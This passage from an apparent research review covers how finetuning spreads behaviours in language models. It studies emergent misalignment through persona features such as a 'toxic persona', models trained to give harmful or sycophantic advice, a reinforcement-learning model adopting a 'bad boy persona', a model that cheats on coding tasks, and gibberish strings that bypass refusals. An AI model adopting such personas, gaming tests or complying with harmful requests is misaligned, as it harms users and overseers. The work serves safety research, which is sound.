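If finetuning changes the character that a model imitates, researchers might be able to find that character in the model's activations. Wang and colleagues looked for it in GPT-4o with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations into many features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers trained their autoencoder on activations from pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features.

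They then narrowed the list in two steps. First, they measured how active each feature was on 44 test prompts, before and after finetuning on bad advice or insecure code, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity increased the most. Next, they *steered* the original GPT-4o by adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model wrote its answer. They kept the ten features that most strongly caused misaligned answers with no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting the same features from misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

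Wang and colleagues call the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or the villain of a fan-fiction story. Many of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues propose that finetuning strengthens these features because they make the bad training answers more likely, which reduces the training loss. The features also affect answers on other subjects, so the model becomes misaligned there too.

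OpenAI reported that steering away from the toxic persona almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but removed less of it in the model trained on bad legal information. A single evil character is therefore too simple an explanation. Obviously bad advice tended to activate a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and models trained on it gave more satirical or absurd answers. Subtly bad advice tended to activate a feature for understatement.

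Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. They rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona". This experiment addressed the objection that the other models were copying the style of their training data, since another model had written those bad answers when prompted to be incorrect.

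We would expect features to cause misalignment if they were selected for doing so. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) therefore included random features for comparison in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They chose about 30 features in each of four open models, based on the features' descriptions, and steered with each one. About 20% of the chosen features caused misalignment. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B, which responds to attempts to bring out an "evil" assistant, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while finetuning on bad data produced them at most 35% of the time. In three of the models, they also tried 50 random features. At their best settings, these produced misaligned answers 0.2% of the time or less on average, compared with between 2% and 5% for the chosen features.

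Steering against a feature could also reduce misalignment in finetuned models to about 1%. But steering against the features that best caused misalignment in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 failed to remove it across training domains, so a feature that can produce a behavior isn't necessarily the one through which finetuning produced it.

These directions seem to form before the model is trained as an assistant. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the model after all later training. But character doesn't seem to be the only factor. Vetter and colleagues found web documents that strongly activated the harmful features, mostly stories of villains and domination. Finetuning on these documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but finetuning on questions and answers that a language model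 wrote from the same content did. Either the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing must also matter.

### Learning traits from stories

In *Story Imprinting* (2026), finetuning on stories did change the assistant's behavior. The researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people helping each other, each written as the assistant's response to a request for a story. In 100 of them, the helper gave good advice until the other person became insulting, then gave subtly harmful advice. The finetuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A model finetuned only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to insulting users less than 1% of the time.

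In another experiment, helpers in the stories gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they disliked the work. The finetuned assistant became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. No character had said they disliked spreadsheets or turned down such a task, so the model must have picked up the attitude behind the descriptions.

The researchers then tested which characters' traits the assistant adopts. In one set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The assistant picked up the habit of talking about bees more often. When a system prompt made it dismissive, it picked up the habits of dismissive characters more often. The similarity that matters here is between the assistant and the character, which a measure of distance between prompts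 would not capture.

*Story Imprinting* notes a possible conflict with the persona selection model, because the stories contained only humans and gave no direct information about how an AI assistant behaves. The language model may be learning what helpful individuals are like in general.

### Behavioral couplings

In October 2026, Hahm, Jin and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Behavioral Couplings*, creating a link between two behaviors and then checking whether training on one brought out the other. They invented three characters and, for each one, trained a model on 1,000 documents that described the character as having both behaviors, mixed with about as much ordinary web text. They then finetuned the model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the behaviors, and measured how often it showed the other.

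Neither kind of training was enough alone. With both, the second behavior appeared in 49% to 93% of responses from Qwen3.5-9B and in as few as 23% from gpt-oss-20B. For example, a model finetuned to explain science like a rubber duck began urging users to let their friendships lapse.

The researchers also finetuned copies of the Qwen model on similar behaviors that the documents hadn't described. The table shows how often those copies expressed the second behavior. The last column gives the rate when the researchers used a system prompt to request the first behavior instead of doing this finetuning.

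| Character | First behavior | Second behavior | After finetuning on similar behaviors | After a prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees | 0% (cats), 9% (eagles) | 56% |
| Quanquer | Prefers quantum research | Wants to conquer humanity | 0% (AI), 10% (chemistry) | 47% |
| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages friendships | 0% (teacher), 4% (Mickey Mouse) | 45% |

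The owl and eagle datasets had the same number of examples and the same kind of questions, and differed only in their answers. A question about trees is equally far from both datasets. Therefore, neither total exposure nor the distance between prompts can explain why training on the owl dataset produced a love of acacias and training on the eagle dataset rarely did.

A weighted sum based on gradients might still explain this, since the documents might have taught the model to use the same parameters for owls and acacias. Hahm and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea. They extracted a direction for the first behavior, removed its component along the direction for the second, and steered the model with what remained. At the most effective settings, the second behavior still appeared in 60% to 80% of responses, depending on the character. This rules out a simple overlap between the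 two directions as the explanation, but the behaviors might still share parameters in some other way.

The links could also form a chain. The researchers added documents saying that those who discourage friendships also recommend whisky as a present for classmates. After finetuning on the rubber-duck style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of responses, even though no document mentioned both the style and the whisky.

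The instructions for writing the Acaciawl documents included the rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree, so the low rates after finetuning on cats and eagles may reflect something the documents taught directly. The instructions for the Ducky documents had no such rule, and Ducky's results were just as selective.

The other difficulty is that the coupling didn't always work in reverse. Finetuning on the second behavior brought out the first in 100% of responses for Acaciawl and 97% for Quanquer, but in none for Ducky. If the model had simply recognized the character, discouraging friendships should have brought out the rubber-duck voice. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the training answers about friendship may have trained the model away from the duck voice because they were written in an ordinary one. If so, the style of those answers affected how the model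 spoke more than the inferred trait did.

### Adaptive partial pooling

Statisticians have a formula for weighing direct evidence against an inferred pattern. *Adaptive partial pooling* estimates a rate in one context by mixing that context's own record with the average of a group of contexts. Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, tested whether GPT-2, an early language model, makes predictions in this way. In the notation of expression rates, the formula is

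$$\hat r_c = \frac{n_c/\sigma^2}{n_c/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2}\; r_c \;+\; \frac{1/\tau^2}{n_c/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2}\; \bar r$$

$r_c$ is the rate observed in context $c$, $n_c$ is the number of examples from it, and $\bar r$ is the group average. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much examples vary within a context, and $\tau^2$ measures how much the underlying rates vary between contexts. The two weights add up to 1. Multiplying through by $\sigma^2$ shows that $r_c$ has a weight of $n_c/(n_c + \sigma^2/\tau^2)$, as if the group average were worth $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ extra examples.

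Suppose 60% of the responses in a training set are flattering, but none of the responses to tax questions are. Let $\sigma^2 = 0.20$ and $\tau^2 = 0.04$, so that the group average is worth five examples. If tax questions are rare and the model has seen only one, its own record gets a weight of 1/6, and the estimate is

$$\tfrac{1}{6} \times 0 + \tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.6 = 0.5$$

If tax questions are common and the model has seen 95, their record gets a weight of 95/100, and the estimate falls to 3%. The next table adds a case where behavior varies less across contexts and one where it varies more. In each column, the two variances add up to 0.24, the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a 60% rate.

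| Tax examples, none flattering | Contexts nearly alike (τ² = 0.01) | Contexts somewhat different (τ² = 0.04) | Contexts very different (τ² = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 57.5% | 50% | 30% |
| 95 | 11.7% | 3% | 0.6% |

This view clearly differs from the others in contexts with no examples, where the estimate is the group average regardless of how close the nearest example is or how many examples the group contains. But the formula doesn't specify which contexts belong to the group, and similarity may well decide that.

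Kapatsinski trained GPT-2 on an artificial language of three-word strings. The first word was one of 110 context words, the second was X or Y, and the third was A or B. Ten context words always came before one middle word, and the remaining 100 always came before the other. The middle word changed the odds of A, and each context word changed them further by its own random amount, so contexts that shared a middle word formed a group with similar but not identical odds. Kapatsinski generated 50 datasets for each setting, each with 1,000 strings in which a few context words were common and many were rare. He then compared GPT-2 with hierarchical regression, a statistical method that performs partial pooling.

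After one pass through the data, GPT-2 had learned the difference between X and Y but treated all contexts within a group alike. By the 20th pass, it distinguished between contexts in the same group. Its predictions were closest to the true probabilities at the 11th pass, around when a context's rarity affected pooling most. The effect of rarity was no longer significant by the 40th pass, although the group average still had some influence at the 50th.

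GPT-2 relied on the group average more when a context was rare and less when the contexts in the group behaved differently from one another, as the formula predicts. It also relied on the average more in groups with many contexts, although the formula has no term for the number of contexts. Kapatsinski's explanation is that when many contexts behave alike, there is more evidence that the next one will too. Regression showed the same effect more strongly. If the effect also holds for behaviors such as flattery, the same number of examples should spread a behavior further when they come from more contexts.

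The test's design favored partial pooling, because Kapatsinski generated the language from the same kind of model as the regression, and the group label came directly before the word that GPT-2 had to predict. The order of learning also differs from at least one case of emergent misalignment. GPT-2 treated contexts alike at first and separated them later, whereas DeepSeek-V3.1 learned to write insecure code well before it became misaligned on other prompts. Partial pooling could explain this if ordinary conversation counts as a very common context, where the model had already seen many harmless responses in earlier training. GPT-2 had no earlier training on Kapatsinski's invented contexts, so his experiment doesn't test that explanation.

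### Predicting the trait in advance

The view that a model infers a shared trait can fit almost any result if researchers name the trait only after seeing the behavior. When a model trained on old bird names answers that the US has 38 states, it is easy to say that it inferred a 19th-century speaker. Before training, the same names could equally have suggested a collector of old nature books or a habit limited to birds. Betley and colleagues describe their own explanation as post hoc.

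Even complete knowledge of the training data may not be enough to predict the trait. In another of their experiments, each prompt contained a string of digits with a US president's number hidden in a fixed position, and the model learned to respond as that president. They then tested it on presidents left out of training. Some training runs succeeded and others failed, although they differed only in random seed. In the successful runs, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, with no corresponding jump in training loss.

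Proponents of the view can also explain away its failures. Certain strings of gibberish make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that such a string makes a compliant character more plausible, and suggest that it disrupts the model's portrayal of the assistant. That may be right, but if every result that doesn't fit a character counts as a faulty portrayal, no result can count against the view. They say they are unsure how complete the view is.

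The experiments with invented characters answer part of this objection, because Hahm and colleagues specified the second behavior before they trained the model. But they also wrote the description that linked the two behaviors. With ordinary data, nobody knows which links a model has learned from pretraining. Marks and colleagues do make some predictions about more realistic training. For example, they expect an assistant to become more willing to lie in general if it is trained to deny knowing the contents of its system prompt, but not if it is trained to say it can't reveal them.

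Another reply is that researchers can predict how widely a behavior will spread, even if they can't predict which trait the model will infer. Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) that a default persona influences a model's behavior under every system prompt. A trained behavior should spread widely if training changes this persona, and stay narrow if training changes only a more specialized one. They finetuned 120 models, one for each combination of two starting models, four behaviors (including flattery and mentioning goblins) and 15 system prompts. They measured narrowness as how often a model showed the behavior under its training prompt, minus the average rate under other prompts.

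Before finetuning, they also measured how far each system prompt moved the model's activations from their values without one. The greater this distance, the more narrowly the behavior spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. This distance is measured from the default persona, whereas the nearest-context view uses distance from the context where the researchers test the behavior.

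To test whether the distance has a causal effect, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to respond under a "playful" system prompt as it would with no system prompt. When they then taught it flattery under the playful prompt, the gap between that prompt and others was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 26.0 without the first step. A control that aligned one unusual persona with another left the distance almost unchanged but still reduced the gap to 16.9, so part of the drop has some other cause. Mukherjee and colleagues also found a regular relation between how often a trait appears in trained and untrained domains, but it too predicts only how strong a known trait will be, not which trait will appear.

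Persona features can give a warning before a model misbehaves, though only once training has begun. The toxic persona feature did this in the mixtures with 5% bad data. Wang and colleagues also found this feature more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on their main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others. When they compared activations on the finetuning data alone, without the test prompts that bring out misalignment, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that increased the most. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and a developer would have to pick out the relevant features from such a list.

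The collection that produced the 63% and 86% prediction scores can be used to test the view before training. Ye and colleagues assembled 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary training data but induce one of eight behaviors. They optimized the datasets on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, yet many had the same effect on larger models and on models from other families. The effects must therefore depend partly on something these models have in common, which fits the shared-trait view if the models learned similar characters from similar text. But larger language models weren't reliably better at predicting the effects, and choosing between possible behaviors is easier than naming one unprompted. In a stronger test, researchers would write down the trait they expect from each dataset, and how often they expect it to appear in several untrained contexts, before anyone finetunes a model on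 it.

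## Does training in more contexts help once closeness is accounted for?

On the shared-trait view, extra training contexts can spread a behavior further even if the total number of examples stays the same and the added contexts are no closer to the new one. In the three formulas, the number of contexts has no effect of its own. Most experiments that varied the number of contexts also changed closeness and exposure, but a few come close to separating the three.

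### More tasks or more examples

The earliest research on breadth studied skills rather than habits. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 language datasets into twelve clusters, such as translation and reading comprehension. They phrased every task as an instruction and finetuned a 137-billion-parameter model, which they called FLAN. In one experiment, they set three clusters aside and trained on one to seven of the others. Average performance on the three unseen clusters rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it had not leveled off at seven. Research with a larger collection of tasks, Super-NaturalInstructions, also found that more training tasks improved performance on unseen ones.

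Wei and colleagues left out two clusters that were too similar to the test clusters, which limits the role of closeness. But they didn't measure how close the remaining seven were to the test clusters, and each added cluster brought more examples as well as more tasks. Breadth also didn't help models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Instruction tuning made them worse at unseen tasks, possibly because learning roughly 40 tasks used up their capacity.

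Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained small transformers from scratch to rewrite strings of letters. Each prompt contained a rule, such as replacing "ab" with "xyz", and a string to apply it to. Every model got a million examples, but the number of different rules varied between models. When tested on new rules, models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalized, even with thousands of examples of each, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even when each rule appeared only a handful of times. The change came abruptly, at around 400 rules.

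Total exposure can't explain this result, because it was the same for every model. A weighted sum has trouble too. Suppose we divide $N$ examples equally among $k$ rules, drawn at random from the same population as the test rules. The expected sum for a test rule is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{N}{k}\, e^{-d_i/h}\right] = N\, \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-d/h}\right]$$

The number of rules cancels out. With fewer rules, the sum varies more across test rules, so a model should succeed on the few test rules that happen to lie near a trained one. That doesn't fit well with a complete failure to generalize with fewer than 300 rules.

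Adding more rules brings the closest one nearer, but perhaps not by enough. If contexts differ in $D$ independent ways, the distance to the nearest of $k$ random contexts shrinks roughly as $k^{-1/D}$. Going from 300 to 1,000 rules cuts that distance by 70% when $D = 1$ but by only 18% when $D = 6$. Pairs of strings can differ in many ways, so the nearest-context view would hold only if $f$ were extremely steep in just this range.

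Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that something other than closeness matters. They trained models on rules whose strings followed a strict pattern, which was either repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated sequences (abcabc) or mirror images. Models trained on one pattern scored zero on less patterned strings, and training on both of the first two didn't help. Models trained on all three did generalize if they were trained on more than 500 rules. An arbitrary string isn't much closer to a mirror image than to a run of repeated letters, so the third pattern probably helped by making a general rule the better explanation of the training data. It is unclear why two patterns weren't enough.

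The researchers found a similar benefit from variety when they finetuned the pretrained model Llama-2-7B on a harder task that involved replacing a word and then encrypting it. But flattery and refusal may not show such a sharp threshold because, unlike string rewriting, they have no single correct procedure that works for every input.

More recent results on breadth show smaller effects. *RoboFollow* (2026) describes finetuning a robot-control model on 16 tasks and testing it at four levels, L0 to L3. Doubling the demonstrations per task from 25 to 50 raised scores by 4 to 6 points at every level, so the gaps of about 55 and 48 points between L0 and the two lowest-scoring levels hardly changed. Using five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised scores by 6 points at L1 and 12 points at L3. At L2, three wordings helped, but five did no better than one.

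Training on more tasks can also change a model internally without making it better at new tasks. In their arithmetic experiments, Meng and colleagues used a linear formula to predict the answers to untrained tasks from a model's activations. The formula explained 20% of the variation in the answers for models trained on one task and 37% for models trained on sixteen. Yet the sixteen-task models were worse than the eight-task models at learning to find the preceding number. They had also learned some of their training tasks less well, with accuracy at addition falling from 86% to 35%.

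### Robot editors trained on 2, 16 and 112 tasks

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, measured both breadth and the distance to the closest training context. They started with a policy, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements, and left it unchanged. They trained smaller networks, called editors, each of which adjusts the policy's actions before a simulated robot carries them out. They tested the editors on 18 tasks that were new to the editors. The policy had already trained on these tasks, so the experiment tests how far corrections spread, not whether a robot can do something entirely new.

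An editor *rescues* an episode if the policy fails alone and succeeds with the editor, and *harms* it if the opposite happens. Without an editor, the policy succeeded in about 23% of episodes. The table shows results for one kind of editor, which made corrections of limited size.

| Training tasks | Episodes rescued | Episodes harmed | Success with editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 22.8% | 1.0% |
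| 16 | 15.8% | 16.5% | 23.1% |
| 112 | 36.8% | 10.2% | 50.0% |

The editor trained on two tasks succeeded at them 93.5% of the time, but it made the policy fail at almost everything else the policy could already do. The editor trained on 16 tasks fixed about as many failures as it caused.

As the number of training tasks grew, the distance from a test situation to the most similar training situation also fell, from 0.326 to 0.159 after equal amounts of early training. The researchers measured this distance by comparing camera images using the features of a trained visual network. Both the nearest-context and shared-trait views therefore predict the improvement in the table.

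Longer training doesn't explain the improvement from 16 tasks to 112. Huang and colleagues trained the 112-task editors for more updates in total, but also tested them partway through training. The next table compares success rates on the 18 tasks for three kinds of editor. The full-action editor writes a complete new action, and the additive editor adds a correction to the policy's action. Both incur a penalty for differing greatly from the original action. The bounded editor, shown in the previous table, has no such penalty, but the size of its corrections is limited.

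| Editor | 16 tasks, 100,000 updates | 112 tasks, 51,250 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Full-action | 40.3% | 52.0% |
| Additive | 45.1% | 52.9% |
| Bounded | 23.1% | 44.2% |

Every kind of editor did better when trained on seven times as many tasks, even with about half as many updates. For the bounded editor, this advantage also held across random seeds. In three runs with 112 tasks, it succeeded 35% to 47% of the time after about 121,000 updates, compared with 20% to 27% in three runs with 16 tasks.

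To test whether closeness matters when breadth is fixed, the researchers ran the 16-task editors on 96 more tasks. They calculated each task's average distance to the closest training situation, this time using each editor's own visual features. The table shows how many percentage points the editors added to the policy's success rate on the closest, middle and farthest 32 tasks.

| Editor | Closest | Middle | Farthest | Rank correlation of distance and gain |
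|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-action | 34.4 | 24.9 | 6.0 | −0.37 |
| Additive | 31.9 | 20.8 | 11.9 | −0.33 |
| Bounded | 20.8 | 1.2 | 6.3 | −0.18 |

For the first two editors, gains clearly fell as distance increased. For the bounded editor, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.37 to +0.03, so the data don't establish a relationship. Distance was almost unrelated to the policy's success rate on its own, so that rate doesn't explain the pattern. But the tasks may differ in other ways. Even a correlation of −0.37 would leave most of the variation between tasks unexplained.

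Test tasks in scenes with no training tasks give a rough measure of the effect of breadth while limiting closeness. On these tasks, the full-action editor rescued 13.0% of episodes after training on 16 tasks and 38.0% after training on 112. The rate rose from 18.6% to 26.8% for the additive editor and from 8.0% to 27.3% for the bounded one. Breadth therefore seems to help even when no training task shares the scene. However, the set of test tasks differs slightly between the two conditions (eleven tasks with 16 training tasks and eight with 112), and training situations from other scenes can still be more or less similar to the test situations.

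What the editors learned may explain why breadth helped. The researchers replaced each 112-task editor's corrections with a single fixed correction, the average over its training tasks. The bounded editor's success rate fell by only 3 points, which could be due to chance. It had mostly learned one adjustment that worked almost everywhere, which is close to what the shared-trait view predicts. The full-action and additive editors lost 18 and 12 points, so more of their success depended on responding to the situation, which could be why distance predicted their gains better than the bounded editor's.

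Part of that common adjustment may have corrected a problem with the setup. To work with the editors, the policy replanned after every five actions instead of its usual eight. With eight, it succeeded 41% of the time without any editor. A problem shared by every task should be unusually easy to correct across tasks, so these experiments may overstate how much broad training helps with behaviors that need different responses in different contexts.

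### Sources that help and sources that hurt

Adding a training source helps only if it teaches something useful for the new context. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model by reinforcement learning on one category of visual puzzle at a time, then tested it on unseen puzzles from all six categories. The table shows the change in score from the original model, in points.

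| Trained on | Algorithms | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

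The researchers conclude that training on categories with varied skills transfers broadly, and that training on narrow ones can do harm. They rank the categories by adding up the gains from training on each one, which puts cognition first with 33.1 points and geometry last with 17.1. But those totals include the gain on the training category itself. Without that gain, cognition drops to fifth, with 16.4 points, and algorithms come first, with 27.8. This comparison is still uneven, because training on any category improved cognition scores, which adds to every total except cognition's own. Geometry is last either way, so the evidence that narrow training transfers poorly is stronger than the evidence that varied training transfers well.

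In the columns for algorithms, graphs and logic, training on at least one other category helped more with unseen puzzles than training on the same category did. This is a problem for the nearest-context view, which predicts that training on the same category helps most. The differences are mostly small, though, and could be due to chance. A category label may also be a poor measure of distance, as topic labels were in Askin and colleagues' experiments on bad advice.

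The same team found larger differences between games that take many turns. Training on FrozenLake, in which the player crosses a frozen grid, raised the score on that game by 97 points but lowered the score on 2048, a game of merging numbered tiles, by 2.7. Training on Minesweeper raised the FrozenLake score by 45 points, while training on FrozenLake raised the Minesweeper score by only 6.5. Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this asymmetry alone. The games would also have to differ in how easily a model can improve at them, which is possible in the versions of the formulas that give each context its own curve.

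Results for text-based reasoning are similarly mixed. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the training domains and fell by 3.2 points in others. Training on mathematics generally helped with coding, and vice versa, but neither reliably helped with law, finance or medicine.

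The four models trained on both mathematics and code lost an average of 10.7 points in unseen domains, whereas the ten trained on only one of the two gained 1.0. This gap could appear even if breadth does no harm, because the models were tested on different domains. Coding counts as unseen for a model trained only on mathematics, while a model trained on both has only the more distant subjects left. Adding a context to the training data removes it from the unseen set, and if it was one of the easier contexts, the average falls even when the model gets no worse at anything. A fair test of breadth needs the same unseen contexts for every model.

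Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each. One copy trained on mathematics, one on code and one on a mixture of other subjects. None improved significantly overall outside its training domain. The copy trained on the mixture improved at mathematics but got worse at the kind of knowledge questions it had trained on, so varied training data did not guarantee transfer to similar questions.

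### Why spreading out examples could matter

Zhao (2026), in *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence*, gives a mathematical reason to expect a benefit from breadth at fixed exposure. The subject is how people learn that a language doesn't allow a certain expression. If learners never hear an expression, it may be forbidden, or the people around them may simply use it rarely. Suppose that each context has its own rate $\theta$ of using a permitted expression, and that these rates vary independently around a shared average. For any two numbers of observations $a$ and $b$, Zhao proves that

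$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\theta)^{a+b}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\theta)^{a}\right]\, \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\theta)^{b}\right]$$

The left side is the probability that a permitted expression never appears in $a + b$ observations from one context, and the right side is the same probability when the observations are split between two contexts. The inequality holds because a context with a high value of $(1-\theta)^a$ also has a high value of $(1-\theta)^b$. One low rate can explain every absence in a single context, but absences in two contexts require two low rates, so they are stronger evidence that the expression is forbidden.

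The same reasoning applies to a behavior that is always present, with $\theta$ in place of $1-\theta$. Suppose a training set contains 16 responses, all flattering. One explanation is that the speaker always flatters. Another is that the speaker always flatters in half of all contexts and flatters half the time in the rest.

| Source of the 16 responses | Probability if habits vary | Evidence for a speaker who always flatters |
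|---|---|---|
| 1 context | 0.500 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 contexts, 4 responses each | 0.080 | 13 to 1 |
| 16 contexts, 1 response each | 0.010 | 100 to 1 |

The evidence becomes 50 times as strong with no extra examples. Zhao also shows that when the learner is unsure of the shared average and has many observations, the evidence grows with the logarithm of the number of contexts, but only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of observations in each. On the same logarithmic scale, going from 100 to 10,000 contexts adds about 4.6 units of evidence, while going from 100 to 10,000 observations per context adds about 0.7.

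These results depend on the contexts having independent rates, so sixteen rewordings of the same tax question would count as roughly one context. As with the old bird names, the evidence can't rule out a speaker who shows the behavior only in the trained contexts. Finetuning may not weigh evidence this way, although in Kapatsinski's test of partial pooling, GPT-2 did rely more on a group's average when the group contained more contexts.

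### An experiment that would separate the causes

A decisive experiment would independently vary the distance to the closest training context, the number of contexts and the total number of examples. Suppose the closest context is at distance 1 or 3 from the test context, all the others are at distance 4, and researchers train on 2 or 16 contexts with 1,600 or 16,000 examples divided equally among them. The table shows the expression rate that the simplest form of each view predicts, except that for the weighted-sum view it shows the sum itself, with $h = 1$.

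| Closest distance | Contexts | Examples | Nearest-context | Total-exposure | Weighted sum | Shared-trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,600 | Higher | Lower | 309 | Lower |
| 1 | 16 | 1,600 | Higher | Lower | 64 | Higher |
| 3 | 2 | 1,600 | Lower | Lower | 54 | Lower |
| 3 | 16 | 1,600 | Lower | Lower | 32 | Higher |
| 1 | 2 | 16,000 | Higher | Higher | 3,090 | Lower |
| 1 | 16 | 16,000 | Higher | Higher | 643 | Higher |
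| 3 | 2 | 16,000 | Lower | Higher | 545 | Lower |
| 3 | 16 | 16,000 | Lower | Higher | 325 | Higher |

The nearest-context and total-exposure views predict that increasing the number of training contexts from 2 to 16 won't change the expression rate. The weighted-sum view predicts a lower rate, because fewer examples are left in the closest context. Only the shared-trait view predicts a higher rate, assuming the extra contexts differ enough to rule out narrower explanations.

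A further comparison could vary the number of contexts without changing the weighted sum. Researchers could keep 100 examples in the closest context, at distance 1, and put the remaining 1,500 either in one context at distance 4 or across fifteen contexts at that distance. The closest distance, the total and the weighted sum (64) would all stay the same. If the behavior spread further with fifteen contexts, none of the three formulas could explain it.

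Researchers would need to choose the measure of distance in advance, use several sets of contexts and several random seeds, and check that each model had learned the behavior in its training contexts. Without that check, a weak result might only mean that a model had too little training in each context, as probably happened with sixteen arithmetic tasks.

The experiment should use a safety behavior, because safe conduct may carry over to new tasks less easily than skill does. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents, including a simulated drone and a language model handling customer-relations tasks, to imitate either a teacher that did its tasks safely or one that ignored safety. The agents imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but had considerably more trouble imitating the safe one on new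 tasks.

The researchers' explanation is that safe conduct changes more sharply from one task to the next. For a simple control problem, they proved that in many cases the best safe strategy has a higher Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the strategy can change per unit of distance between tasks. If an agent matches its teacher on every training task, and neither strategy has a Lipschitz constant above $L$, the agent's error on a new task is at most

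$$2L \min_i d_i$$

This bound depends only on the closest training task. When $L$ doubles, the closest task must be half as far away to give the same guarantee. More examples of tasks the agent has already mastered don't tighten the bound, but a new task does if it is closer than the existing ones.

Researchers may not yet have run the full experiment for a safety behavior, but Askin and colleagues' grid of three topics and four tasks could support a small version. For any test cell, two other cells share its task and six share neither its task nor its topic. Researchers could train models on 100 harmful examples from one of the two cells that share the task and 1,500 from the unrelated cells, either all from one cell or split equally among the six. They would then compare how often the models gave harmful answers in the test cell, and repeat this with different cells so that one unusually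 influential cell couldn't determine the result.

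## Does stronger training carry a behavior further?

Developers can strengthen a behavior without adding contexts, for example by raising the learning rate or training on the same data several times. This makes the behavior more common in the training context, and usually in others too. As training gets stronger, the behavior's rate in other contexts might catch up with its rate in the training context, or it might keep a fixed relation to that rate in each context.

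Mukherjee and colleagues measured this relation by finetuning five open models: Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Falcon Mamba-7B, which isn't a transformer. They trained some models to give unsafe advice about either medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on the other topic and on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social advice. They trained other models to be sycophantic, or agree excessively with the user, when giving either legal or medical advice, and also tested these on finance, security and sports.

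They varied the learning rate over a millionfold range, so some models barely changed and others learned the behavior almost completely. With Qwen2.5-14B, they also varied the number of examples, the number of passes through the data, the batch size and the weight decay (a penalty that keeps parameters small). They measured each run's expression rate in the trained domain and in each untrained domain.

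### Converting a pair of rates by hand

Raw rates are awkward to compare because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. The *probit* transform removes these limits. The probit of a rate is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 2.5% becomes −1.96. This stretches the scale near its ends, so going from 89% to 99% is a step of 1.10, compared with 0.25 for going from 50% to 60%.

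Rates of exactly 0% and 100% have no finite probit. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore add half a response to the count $k$ and one to the total $n$:

$$\tilde r = \frac{k + 0.5}{n + 1}$$

Suppose a model trained on unsafe medical advice gives unsafe answers to 205 of 256 medical questions and 122 of 396 DIY questions. The corrected rates are 205.5/257 = 0.800 and 122.5/397 = 0.309. A table of the normal distribution gives probits of 0.84 and −0.50. These two numbers are one point on a graph, and the claim is that the points from many training runs lie close to a line:

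$$\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform, $\alpha$ is the intercept and $\beta$ is the slope. For medicine and DIY, the slope was between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on how the researchers judged the answers. With a slope of 0.6, the invented model has an intercept of −0.50 − 0.6 × 0.84, or about −1.0. The next table uses that line to predict other pairs of rates.

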